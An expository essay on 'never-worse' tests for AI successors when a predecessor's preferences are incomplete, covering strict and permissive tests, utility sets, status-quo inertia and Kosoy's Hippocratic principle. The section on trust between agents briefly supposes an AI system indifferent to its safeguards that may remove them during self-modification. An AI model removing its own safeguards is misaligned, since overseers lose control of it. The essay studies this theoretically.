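# Never-worse tests for AI successors when the predecessor's preferences are incomplete or undefined

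## What a never-worse test asks, and what it assumes about preferences

A never-worse test is a rule for deciding whether a more capable decision-maker (the successor) may take over from a less capable one (the predecessor). A successor is acceptable only if its choices are no worse, by the predecessor's own preferences, than what the predecessor would have done. In some versions the standard comes instead from a principal, the person or group on whose behalf the system acts. The rule sets only a minimum, so the successor does not have to find the best option, which the predecessor might fail to recognise anyway.

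Suppose a woman who has grown vegetables on the same plot for thirty years hands it over to a better gardener. She doesn't need to know what the new gardener will plant, but she wants some assurance that she won't later wish she had kept gardening it herself.

The AI version has the same structure. An AI system helps to write the code and run the training for the next version, which then makes the decisions that the old one used to make. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, describes the problem from the older system's side: it has to build a more capable system that is still aligned to it. The problem is now a practical one because AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, although no system can yet design and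 develop its successor alone. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

### The rule and the preferences behind it

For each decision, let *b* be the baseline, the result if the predecessor had kept deciding, and let *s* be the successor's result. The successor fails the test if *s* is worse than *b* by the predecessor's preferences.

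Both quantities are hard to know. Nobody observes *b* once the successor has taken over, and if the successor is more capable, the predecessor usually cannot work out *s* in advance. Demski remarks in *Seeking Collaborators* that trusting someone is easy if you can anticipate everything they will do, but that this is unrealistic. Even if somebody knew *s* and *b* exactly, the test could still fail to give an answer, because the predecessor's preferences may not rank the two.

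To see how, it helps to have the standard definitions. Decision theorists write preferences as a relation ≽ on a set of options, where x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y for the person whose preferences they are. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. Indifference, x ∼ y, means that both hold. Two further properties do most of the work:

- *Transitivity*: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
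- *Completeness*: for any two options x and y, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, observe that most work on the preferences of people and artificial agents takes both for granted. Often the notation itself implies the assumption. Suppose a function *v* gives every option a number, and x ≽ y exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y). Completeness follows because, given any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. So anyone who gives an AI system a single score to maximise has assumed completeness, whether they meant to or not.

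It is easy to see where completeness might fail. One of Cailloux and Destercke's illustrations happens to be a garden, where the owner judges each vegetable by its taste, the number of meals it will yield and the price of planting it. Suppose our old gardener would have planted potatoes, for sixty rather dull meals. If the new gardener gets seventy meals out of potatoes of the same taste at the same price, that is plainly an improvement. The technical name for this is Pareto dominance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a paper on aligning AI models with several objectives at once, gives the usual definition for policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. With J⁽ᵐ⁾(π) as the score of policy π on objective *m*, policy π Pareto-dominates π′ if

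J⁽ᵐ⁾(π) ≥ J⁽ᵐ⁾(π′) for every *m*, and J⁽ᵏ⁾(π) > J⁽ᵏ⁾(π′) for at least one *k*.

Now suppose the new gardener plants tomatoes instead, which yield forty delicious meals at the same price. Neither crop dominates the other. If the old gardener ranks crops only by dominance, her preferences are transitive but incomplete.

She could try to force an answer by counting criteria, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose x counts as at least as good as y whenever it matches or beats y on at least two of three criteria. In an erratum, Cailloux and Destercke give three options that break transitivity under this rule: (2,0,1), (1,2,0) and (0,1,2). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A gardener who started at (1,2,0) could go through three successors, each an improvement on the last, and end up where she began. Their full rule adds a veto, so that x cannot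 count as at least as good as y if it falls short by two or more on any criterion. Each winner in the cycle falls short by two on one criterion, so the veto removes the cycle but leaves no ranking between any of the three options.

### One test becomes two

With complete preferences, "not worse than the baseline" and "at least as good as the baseline" mean the same thing. Suppose *s* is not worse than *b*, so b ≻ s is false. By completeness, either s ≽ b or b ≽ s. If b ≽ s, then s ≽ b must hold too, because otherwise b ≻ s would be true by the definition of strict preference.

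Without completeness the argument breaks at its second step, because neither s ≽ b nor b ≽ s need hold. The successor's result can then be better than the baseline, equally good, worse, or none of these. In that last case there are two ways to read the rule:

- The *strict test* accepts the successor only if s ≽ b. Silence counts as failure.
- The *permissive test* accepts the successor unless b ≻ s. Silence counts as a pass.

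The strict test rejects the tomatoes and the permissive test accepts them. The rule "the successor must never do worse" could mean either test, and when preferences are incomplete, the choice between them can matter more than anything else in the rule.

Each test has an obvious drawback. A successor that copies its predecessor always passes the strict test, since every option is at least as good as itself. When the predecessor's preferences have many gaps, copying may be almost the only way to pass. Under this test, the new gardener can grow better potatoes but can't use her talent for tomatoes.

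The permissive test can approve a series of handovers that leaves the predecessor with something she considers strictly worse than what she had. Suppose the plot currently yields seventy meals of potatoes. A successor switches to tomatoes, which the old gardener cannot rank against the seventy meals of potatoes, and passes. A second successor then switches back to potatoes but gets only sixty meals. The old gardener cannot rank these against the tomatoes either, so the second successor also passes, even though she strictly prefers seventy meals of potatoes to sixty. The strict test prevents this if preferences are transitive, because s₁ ≽ b and s₂ ≽ s₁ together give s₂ ≽ b. The permissive test could be fixed by comparing every later successor with the original baseline, but then somebody would have to keep working out what a predecessor who left several handovers ago would have done.

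Some formal work goes further than the strict test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an AI system helping a person as an assistance game in which the players compare acts by dominance alone. One player chooses an act *o* whenever the alternative *x* is not better than *o*, so if *o* is the baseline, the player chooses it even when the two are exactly tied.

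### Where the silence comes from

When the predecessor's preferences don't settle a comparison, the test can count it as a pass or a failure. How bad either choice is depends on why the preferences don't settle it, and there are three quite different reasons.

**Preference gaps.** Someone who doesn't favor either of two options may think them equally good, or she may have no ranking of them. We can distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

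Ruth Chang, who named this the small-improvement argument, puts it in general form. Suppose A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. Then A and B are not equally good, since A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B would give A+ ≻ B by transitivity. If the old woman in the garden is offered sixty-two meals of potatoes instead of sixty and still can't choose between potatoes and tomatoes, she has a preference gap.

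The difference matters because indifference is a verdict that two options tie, which both tests accept, while a gap is the absence of a verdict. Confusing the two also causes errors later. Suppose somebody records the old gardener's shrug as "potatoes (60) and tomatoes equally good". It then follows that sixty-two meals of potatoes are better than the tomatoes. If sixty-two meals is next year's baseline, even the permissive test will reject a successor who plants tomatoes, because of a preference the old gardener never had.

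Not everyone accepts that the argument establishes real gaps. Some philosophers hold that the options do stand in a ranking and we merely lack the knowledge to see it. On that view the silence might end with more information, and the strict test looks like a sensible holding position in the meantime. John Broome and others put the appearance of gaps down to vagueness: one of the ordinary relations (better, worse, equally good) holds, but it is indeterminate which, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. This doesn't rescue the single test. It moves the fork up a level, because one must now choose between "determinately at least as good" and "not determinately worse". Chang herself thinks that such options can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable, as Mozart and Michelangelo might be in creativity. That view is kindest to the permissive test, since a pass would then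 reflect a real relation between the options. (The encyclopedia's subject is mostly value, and a predecessor's preferences need not track value. But versions of the argument for preferences are older. Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.)

**Conflicting preferences.** Sometimes the record contains two conflicting verdicts on the same choice. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and colleagues on a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. When the experimenters asked 104 people to choose directly, 48% took the complete clean-up. They gave another 170 people a matching task, in which respondents see one programme in full and supply the missing figure that would make the other equally attractive. Only 12% of those answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up.

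These were different groups of people, so the experiment does not show any one person contradicting themselves, but it does show that the method of asking shifts the answer in a predictable direction. Cailloux and Destercke therefore resist the explanation that people have complete preferences and report them with random noise. They count something as a preference only if it is stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of presentation, and by that definition completeness fails. If a predecessor's direct choices favour one option and her matching answers favour the other, the result of a never-worse test depends on which method the tester chooses.

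A gap and a conflict can look identical in the data. A person with a gap who is forced to choose will still choose something, perhaps potatoes on Monday and tomatoes on Thursday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that people who supply preference data for aligning AI systems generally have to pick one of two alternatives, and have no way to record that they cannot compare them. The paper concludes that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one missing answer option, but the narrower point seems right that nobody can recover gaps from answers to a form that gave people no way to report them. To detect gaps, one study cited by Cailloux and Destercke let people declare two options incomparable, and another inferred a gap when people would pay a small price to put off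 the decision.

**Undefined preferences.** Suppose the new gardener proposes to stop growing vegetables and sell carbon credits on the plot. The old gardener has never heard of carbon credits, so she has no attitude to them at all. The small-improvement test shows how this differs from a gap. A woman who can't rank potatoes against tomatoes still knows that seventy meals of potatoes are better than sixty. But the old gardener can't say whether one package of carbon credits is better than another, because she lacks the concepts to say what would make it better.

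The closest philosophical concept is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls noncomparability, where the standard of comparison does not apply to the items. For example, the number four and the colour blue cannot be compared for tastiness. Philosophers mostly set such cases aside as irrelevant to practical reasoning. That is reasonable for the tastiness of numbers, but carbon credits might matter a great deal to the old gardener once she understood them, and a more capable successor is the kind of agent that will come up with options its predecessor cannot describe. A related problem, called an ontological crisis, arises when an agent replaces the world model in which its goal was written.

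### Trust between agents

Research on self-modifying AI includes a condition similar to the never-worse test. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks which properties of an agent "tile", meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. It defines trust as a relation between two agents, each at a single moment. Given a specified set of possible modifications, a trustor trusts a trustee when the trustor "does not prefer to modify the trustee, given the opportunity". The two may be separate agents or earlier and later stages of the same one. A human might be the trustor and an AI system the trustee, or the other way round, as when a person wants to shut the system down and the system has to be content to let them.

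Here *k* means leaving the trustee alone and *m* means some modification. Trust requires only that m ≻ k be false for every *m* in the set, not that k ≽ m, so it has the form of the permissive test. If the set includes overwriting the successor's choice with the one the predecessor would have made, trust implies that the successor passes the permissive never-worse test on that choice, at least in the predecessor's expectation.

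Having no motive to change something is weaker than having a motive to preserve it. The difference is minor when preferences are complete, but when they are incomplete it affects whether the definition serves its purpose. Demski and colleagues want assurance that an AI system will not be motivated to remove its safeguards. Suppose the system has a preference gap between keeping a safeguard and removing it. By the definition, it trusts its future self with the safeguard in place. But it also has no preference for keeping the safeguard, so it may remove it if it settles such cases arbitrarily.

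Their theorems avoid this problem because they assume a single utility function *u*. They concern updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. By Theorem 1, an agent that chooses its whole policy this way does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modification, so under this assumption the two have equal expected utility.

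Theorem 3 covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and cannot foresee exactly what it will do later, which is closer to a real handover. It needs five assumptions, one of which Demski and colleagues call rather strong, and it concludes that the expected utility of any self-modifying action is at most that of the best action without self-modification. Because expected utilities are numbers, any two can be compared, so the permissive wording "does not strictly prefer to modify" is equivalent here to "finds not modifying at least as good".

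If preferences are incomplete, with, say, several utility functions in place of one, the central step of Theorem 1 still seems to hold, since identical behaviour could have identical value under each function. The proof of Theorem 3 does not carry over as written, because it takes a maximum at almost every step, and under dominance there may be no best action, only a set of undominated actions. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski guesses that the nearest open problems mainly concern AI systems whose values are "entirely pinned down in a strong sense", and he lists unknown values, stakeholders who disagree and ontological crises as extensions still to be worked out.

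Reflective endorsement is a rival standard that uses no baseline. Under it, a successor's choice is acceptable if the predecessor would approve of it after learning and thinking more. Cailloux and Destercke describe something close to this when they allow a model of preferences to follow the rules a person accepts after careful thought. For example, a recruiter who discovers a bias in past hiring may want a procedure that contradicts those past decisions.

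## A successor judged by several utility functions at once

A set of several utility functions, called a utility set, can represent incomplete preferences. One option dominates another if every function in the set scores the first at least as high as the second. The dominance is strict if at least one function scores the first higher. The strict test accepts a successor only if its result dominates the baseline. The permissive test accepts a successor unless the baseline strictly dominates its result.

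### A handover with two goods

Suppose the old gardener cares about vegetables and flowers, and gives each year on the plot a score for each. If she kept the plot, the scores would be (5, 5), with vegetables first. She wants more of both but has no exact exchange rate between them. Four gardeners apply to take over, and suppose we know that their scores would be (7, 6), (9, 4), (11, 1) and (4, 4).

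We can write an exchange rate as a weight *w* on vegetables, which leaves 1 − *w* for flowers. Each weight gives one utility function for a result with *v* for vegetables and *f* for flowers:

u_w(v, f) = w·v + (1 − w)·f

The baseline scores 5 at every weight. The applicants score as follows:

- (7, 6) scores 6 + *w*, which is always more than 5.
- (9, 4) scores 4 + 5*w*, which is at least 5 if *w* is at least 0.2.
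- (11, 1) scores 1 + 10*w*, which is at least 5 if *w* is at least 0.4.
- (4, 4) always scores 4.

If we first allow every weight from 0 to 1, the set includes a function that counts only flowers and one that counts only vegetables. Both (9, 4) and (11, 1) are worse than the baseline by the flowers-only function and better by the vegetables-only function, so the utility set doesn't rank either one against the baseline.

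Now suppose the old gardener can say that each good deserves at least 30% of the weight, so that *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score of (9, 4) then runs from 5.5 to 7.5, so (9, 4) passes the strict test. The score of (11, 1) runs from 4 to 8, so there is still no verdict.

| Successor's result | Any weight | Weights from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 6) | passes both tests | passes both tests |
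| (9, 4) | passes only the permissive test | passes both tests |
| (11, 1) | passes only the permissive test | passes only the permissive test |
| (4, 4) | fails both tests | fails both tests |

Each result can be seen as a trade. The gardener who gets (9, 4) gains four vegetable points and loses one flower point, which is worthwhile if a vegetable point is worth at least a quarter of a flower point. The one who gets (11, 1) gains six vegetable points and loses four flower points, so a vegetable point has to be worth at least two thirds of a flower point. At *w* = 0.3, a vegetable point is worth three sevenths of a flower point, which is enough for the first trade but not the second.

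Narrowing the set of utility functions never turns a strict pass into a failure, but it can settle a case where the functions disagreed, in either direction. If the old gardener had said that vegetables deserve at most 15% of the weight, (9, 4) would score at most 4.75 and fail both tests. The narrower set must still include her actual weight. If that weight is 0.1 and somebody records a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the strict test accepts (9, 4), which she would score at 4.5.

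### When a utility set can stand in for preferences

The example assumed that a set of functions captures what the old gardener prefers. Economists have proved theorems about when this is true for preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities (a guaranteed outcome is a lottery with only one possible outcome). For complete preferences, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which a single utility function, averaged over the outcomes, ranks every lottery.

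*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory for preferences that may be incomplete. There is still a function *u* such that u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. In the garden example, u_0.5 is such a function. It assigns 6 to (11, 1) and 5 to the baseline, although the old gardener has no preference between them.

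Such a function can establish a permissive pass, but no value of u(s) can establish a strict one. If u(s) is at least u(b), she cannot strictly prefer the baseline, because then *b* would have the higher number. An AI system that maximises one such function will therefore pass the permissive test against any baseline it could have chosen, but much of what it does may fail the strict test.

In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. He repaired it either by restricting it to preferences defined by finitely many linear functions or by strengthening the Archimedean assumption, which limits how much more one thing can matter than another.

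A utility set works in both directions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the central theorem in 2004, and Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, restates and extends it. In plain words, the axioms are:

- *Reflexivity*: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- *Transitivity*: the same property as before, now for lotteries.
- *Independence*: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, neither creates nor removes a ranking between them.
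- *Continuity*: if p stays at least as good as q while both change gradually towards some limit, it is still at least as good at the limit.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every *u* in *U*,

where E_p[u] is the average of *u* over the outcomes of p. So anyone who accepts the axioms may replace the question "is the successor's result at least as good as the baseline?" with "does every function in *U* agree that it is?"

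The theorem depends on the exact form of continuity assumed. Dubra and his coauthors allowed lotteries over any compact space of outcomes, but left open whether the theorem holds for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti shows that it does if the set is finite or countable, but that for every uncountable set, some preferences satisfy all the axioms and yet have no utility set. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) reach a similar positive result in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, using a different continuity condition, for spaces of options with countable dimension. These complications do not affect a handover with a short list of outcomes.

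Continuity can also fail in ordinary cases. Suppose the old gardener would not give up any flowers for any quantity of vegetables, but uses vegetables to break ties. No set of utility functions represents her preferences, because a function that gives vegetables any weight will rank some trade she refuses as an improvement, and a set without such a function cannot break the ties.

For preferences that are not transitive, Leonetti gives a more complicated representation that uses several sets of functions instead of one and also does not require continuity. One lottery is at least as good as another if each set contains at least one function that ranks it at least as high. That function can differ from one comparison to the next, so the rankings can form a cycle, as they did for the three gardens ranked by counting criteria. Passing the strict test at each of several handovers would then no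 longer guarantee a pass against the original baseline.

The theorem does not support accepting a successor by majority vote among the utility functions. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, (11, 1) at least matches the baseline at 75% of the weights, but the theorem does not justify accepting it on that basis.

However, the set is only "essentially" unique, meaning that the preferences stay the same if we add a constant to any function, multiply it by a positive number, or include weighted averages of functions already in the set. So u_0.3 and u_0.7 alone represent the same preferences as the whole interval between them. With only those two functions, (11, 1) wins 50% of the votes. If we use the whole interval but list the functions by the value of a vegetable point in flower points, which runs from 3/7 to 7/3, it wins 87.5%. The old gardener's preferences don't determine which percentage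 to use.

The size of a loss has the same problem. Under u_0.3, (11, 1) is one point worse than the baseline, which sounds tolerable. Multiplying u_0.3 by ten makes the loss ten points without changing her preferences.

**Adding the goods up.** The garden example also assumed that each utility function is a weighted sum, which the theorem doesn't imply. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, prove that when utility is a weighted sum, a plan whose expected score is at least as high as another's on every good is at least as good overall. They also show how this can fail when utility is a product. Suppose one plan gives an even chance of scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1) on two goods. Another gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with probability 1/4 each, and (1/3, 1/3) with probability 1/2. The first plan has the higher average on both goods, 1/2 against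 5/12. But if the goods are useful only in combination, so that utility is the product of the two scores, the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 1/18. A tester who checks each good separately could therefore approve a successor that the predecessor would consider worse.

### How fast the tests lose power

The strict test requires a change from the baseline to pass under every utility function in the set, which gets harder as the set grows. Suppose a change is equally likely to raise or lower each of *n* utility functions, independently. It raises all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 25% for two functions, about 3% for five and about 0.1% for ten. With ten functions, the strict test therefore rejects about 99.9% of such changes. The permissive test has the opposite problem, because it rejects only changes that lower all ten and so accepts about 99.9%. The two tests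 give different results for about 99.8% of these changes.

A more capable successor should have a better than even chance of improving on each function. If that chance is 90%, it improves on all ten about 35% of the time. With a hundred functions, this falls to about 0.003%, so even a capable successor will probably fail the strict test if the set is large and the functions are independent.

Searching helps more, because a successor that knows the utility set can generate many plans and discard those that would fail. If each plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent plans passes. But that plan may be far from the best the successor could do, so the predecessor may still give up a lot of value by requiring unanimity.

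Assuming independence is often unrealistic, partly because a long list of functions may concern only a few goods. Suppose changes from (5, 5) are equally likely to point in any direction on a graph of vegetables against flowers. If we allow every weight, there are infinitely many functions, yet a quarter of the changes pass the strict test, because a change passes whenever neither good falls. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, about 38% pass. Any change that satisfies the two extreme weights also satisfies every weight between them, so the number of functions is a misleading measure of the test's difficulty.

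Utility functions can also share a loss or a gain. Suppose the old gardener leaves the plot to ten grandchildren, each with a different favourite crop. A change gives each grandchild a separate gain but raises everyone's water cost by the same amount. If the ten gains and the cost increase are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each grandchild has an even chance of coming out ahead. All ten come out ahead exactly when the cost increase is the smallest of the eleven draws. This has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, which is about ninety times what it would be if the grandchildren's outcomes were independent of each other.

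But dependence can also make the strict test harder to pass. If the plot is already full and a change only moves land from one crop to another, any gain for one grandchild is a loss for someone else, so no reallocation passes, however skilled the new gardener is. In the AI case, ten slightly different measures of whether a program works will usually rise and fall together, but ten users competing for the same computing time are more like the grandchildren with a full plot.

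### Why the strict test favours the baseline

The old gardener has no preference between (5, 5) and (11, 1), because the utility functions rank them differently. But the strict test favors whichever result is the baseline. It rejects a successor who gets (11, 1) when the baseline is (5, 5), and one who gets (5, 5) when the baseline is (11, 1), even though her preferences are the same in both cases.

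The economist Truman Bewley made this asymmetry an explicit part of a theory of choice. In Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of a set of utility functions, and prefers one gamble to another if its expected value is higher under every distribution. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. This rule is almost the same as the strict test, except that Bewley's decision maker also turns down ties.

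Bewley thinks inertia explains why people constantly disagree about the future but seldom bet on it outside casinos and race tracks. In his theory, two people who disagree about an event won't bet on it unless one person's lowest probability for the event is higher than the other's highest.

He also uses inertia to answer the standard objection to incomplete preferences, that someone who chooses arbitrarily between incomparable options can end up paying to return to where they started. This cannot happen to someone who moves only to options they prefer. For the same reason, the strict test blocks the move from seventy meals of potatoes to tomatoes and then to sixty meals of potatoes.

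However, Bewley doesn't claim that reason requires inertia. He writes that it would be "equally rational" to choose a plan incomparable to the initial position. The predecessor's preferences alone therefore don't justify the strict test. They rule out a move to (4, 4) but not a move to (11, 1). The strict test forbids the move to (11, 1) because it adds a rule about options that her preferences don't rank against the initial position.

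Inertia also requires a definition of the status quo, and Bewley offers several. In the one that best fits a handover, the status quo is whatever the person was planning before new alternatives appeared, meaning alternatives to which she had previously given a probability of zero. A more capable successor is likely to come up with such alternatives. In a looser version, people make approximate plans and abandon them only if they think they have to in order to do better. The two definitions could give different baselines for a predecessor who was already thinking of changing course.

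In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) describe choice as a two-step process. A person's status quo first limits her to the options that are appealing relative to it, and she then picks the one with the highest utility. Under their stronger axioms, "appealing" means dominating the status quo on a collection of criteria. One of these axioms requires that if she would choose an option from a menu when it is not her status quo, she would choose only that option from the same menu when it is her status quo.

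We can apply this process to the four applicants, with u_0.3 and u_0.7 as the criteria and u_0.7 as the utility for the final choice. Without a status quo, she would choose (11, 1), which scores 8. If she starts at (5, 5), u_0.3 rules that option out, and she chooses (9, 4), which scores 7.5. So the strict test can lead the predecessor to a choice that scores lower than the one she would otherwise make, even on a function she uses herself.

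Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Knetsch on status quo bias. Almost half of the participants chose the first of two goods when they had a free choice, but around 90% of those who started with that good kept it when they could exchange it. Masatlioglu and Ok also point to critical evaluations of experiments like this one. Their 2013 model treats such behaviour as bounded rationality, whereas their 2005 paper, *Rational choice with status quo bias*, presented an earlier version as a theory of rational choice. Both versions model how people choose, while a designer who adopts the strict test for AI successors deliberately builds in a similar bias.

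That is sometimes reasonable, because people know the baseline better than its alternatives and may not be able to undo a bad handover. But if the predecessor picked the baseline from several incomparable options, with no reason to prefer it, the strict test protects an arbitrary choice. The bias disappears if the baseline is bad enough. Against a baseline of (1, 1), all four applicants pass the strict test with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, and even the one who gets (4, 4) is an improvement.

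A designer who wants caution without this bias could judge each option by its lowest score over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler characterised the corresponding rule for probabilities, which Bewley discusses. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest scores are 5 for (5, 5) and 4 for (11, 1), so the designer would choose (5, 5) whichever option is the baseline. The rule can compare any two options, but it needs a common scale for the functions, which the representation theorem doesn't supply. It also ranks (11, 1) and (4, 4) equally, because both have a lowest score of 4, although (11, 1) is better at every weight above 0.3.

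### Two readings of the set

So far, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 could mean two things. The old gardener may have an exact weight that we don't know, or she may have no exact weight, in which case the range completely describes her preferences. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the lack of a verdict on (11, 1) means something different in each case.

Cailloux and Destercke describe methods of both kinds. Robust methods, as they call them, start with a class of possible models of a person's preferences and discard those that conflict with what she has told us. One option is "necessarily" preferred to another if it is preferred in every remaining model. For example, suppose options are described by their values on three criteria, and we know only that a woman prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0) and that her ranking of two options doesn't depend on criteria on which they are equal. It follows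 that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). We can't infer which of (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) she prefers, but she may well have a preference that another question would reveal. Other methods can leave two options incomparable even after she has fully specified her preferences.

When a weight is unknown, asking about it is worthwhile, and the tester doesn't need to find its exact value. Ha and Haddawy propose first removing every plan that is already provably inferior, then asking about the trade-off that is likely to eliminate the most remaining plans. They tried this on the management of blood clots in deep veins. For the garden, the tester can settle the disagreement between the tests by asking whether the old gardener would give up two flower points for three vegetable points. If she would, her weight is at least 0.4 and (11, 1) passes the strict test. If she wouldn't, her weight is below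 0.4 and (11, 1) fails both tests.

If there is a true weight, the tester can also assign probabilities to its possible values, such as a 75% chance that it is at least 0.4. Those probabilities need evidence beyond the utility set itself.

Now suppose no fact determines her weight. Asked the same question, she truthfully has no answer. Asking again or studying her more closely won't produce one, and a form that forces her to choose may create a weight she never had. Bales, Cohen and Handfield trace such cases to goods that a person considers incommensurate in value in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They argue that incomplete preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life and that decision theory should be able to guide people who have them.

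The clearest example may be a predecessor that is a group. Leonetti points out that public policy often ranks options by whether everyone benefits, which leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose a married couple run the plot together, and his weight on vegetables is 0.3 while hers is 0.7. They disagree about (11, 1) even though we know both weights exactly. They could bargain or take turns, but that would be a new decision about how to combine their preferences, because they have no shared preference about (11, 1) to discover.

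On this second reading, information can still help to predict what a successor will produce and show how wide the set is. But learning that the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't narrow it. Karni and Vierø (2021) propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are, and schemes that give people an incentive to reveal this honestly.

Real cases probably combine gaps in the predecessor's preferences with gaps in the tester's knowledge of them. Suppose the old gardener's preferences leave open only which weight between 0.35 and 0.6 is right, and the tester knows only that this range lies somewhere within 0.3 to 0.7. A successor who gets (11, 2) needs a weight of at least one third to pass, so the strict test rejects it at first. Good questions would narrow the tester's range to 0.35 to 0.6, and the successor would then pass. A successor who gets (11, 1) needs a weight of at least 0.4,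 so it would fail however many questions the tester asked, because the gardener's own range includes weights below 0.4.

An observer can't easily tell when further questions stop being useful. The small-improvement test doesn't help, because a person who is merely unsure of her weight will also be unable to choose between (5, 5) and a slightly better version of (11, 1). If her answers settle as she thinks longer, that is some evidence that she is discovering a weight, although she could be creating one as she thinks.

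The case for each test depends on whether there is a true weight. If there is one and it is 0.3, a successor who gets (11, 1) is worse than the baseline, and the permissive test has accepted a real loss. The strict test prevents that, but it also rejects some real improvements until somebody asks the right question. If there is no true weight, accepting (11, 1) involves no such loss. The case for the strict test then has to rest on the other advantages of inertia, such as preventing a gradual decline over several handovers. The test's disadvantages for the predecessor will also remain, however much anyone learns about her.

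## Two published never-worse rules for AI: the Hippocratic principle and non-obstruction

The gardener examples did not settle whether to use the strict or the permissive test. Two published proposals for AI systems in effect use the strict test, although neither is about incomplete preferences. In each, the person the AI helps would otherwise make the decisions herself, so she is both the predecessor and the principal.

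### The Hippocratic principle

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a thread of notes on AI alignment theory, Kosoy proposes that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than letting the user handle them alone. She calls this the Hippocratic principle. To motivate it, she imagines a user who can either run a Hippocratic AI they already have or keep thinking about other designs. The user could also keep thinking about other designs if the AI left them alone, so the principle implies that running the AI is at least as good.

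In the formal version, the user and the AI share one set of input and output channels, such as a single keyboard, and the AI decides at each step which of them controls it. The principle requires that, for every *T*,

E_{υ∼ζ}[ ( E[V_υ(T) | πᵘ_υ, μ_υ] − E[V_υ(T) | πᵃ, μ_υ] )₊ ] ≤ ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

- υ is a universe, meaning one complete hypothesis about the world and the user, including what she values.
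- ζ is the AI's prior, which gives each universe a probability.
- πᵘ_υ is the user's policy in universe υ, and πᵃ is the AI's policy.
- μ_υ is the environment in universe υ, which determines what follows from each action.
- *T* is the event at which we stop and measure the result, such as the end of the harvest. It must happen sooner or later whatever anyone does.
- V_υ(T) is the value of the state at that point, as the user sees it in universe υ.
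- (x)₊ is the positive part of *x*: it equals *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise.
- ε is a small bound.

The difference in the round brackets is what the user would achieve alone minus what the AI would achieve, so it is positive when the AI does worse. If we averaged these differences directly, a large gain in one universe could offset a loss in another. Taking the positive part prevents this by setting every gain to zero before averaging.

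Suppose the AI thinks the user may have any of three value functions, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its plan would change her result by +4, +1 and −2 respectively, compared with what she would do alone. The average gain is 2.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.5, so an AI that maximised expected value would go ahead. But the principle limits the shortfall, which is 0 + 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the plan fails if ε is 0.05.

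If ε is zero, the AI must do at least as well as the user in every universe with positive probability. This is dominance over the utility set, which is the strict test. A positive ε relaxes the test by allowing a loss of size *L* with probability up to ε/*L*. If ε is 0.05, the AI may risk a two-point loss with probability 2.5%, or a fifty-point loss with probability 0.1%.

The AI in the example has two ways to pass. It could run the plan with probability 1/4 and otherwise leave the user in control, which cuts the shortfall to 0.05 and the average gain to 0.625. If it can find out whether she has the third value function, it could instead ask first and run the plan only if she doesn't. The shortfall is then zero and the average gain is 2.7. Asking adds more than 2 to the average gain for a Hippocratic AI, but only 0.2 for an AI that maximises expected value, because that AI would have run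 the plan anyway.

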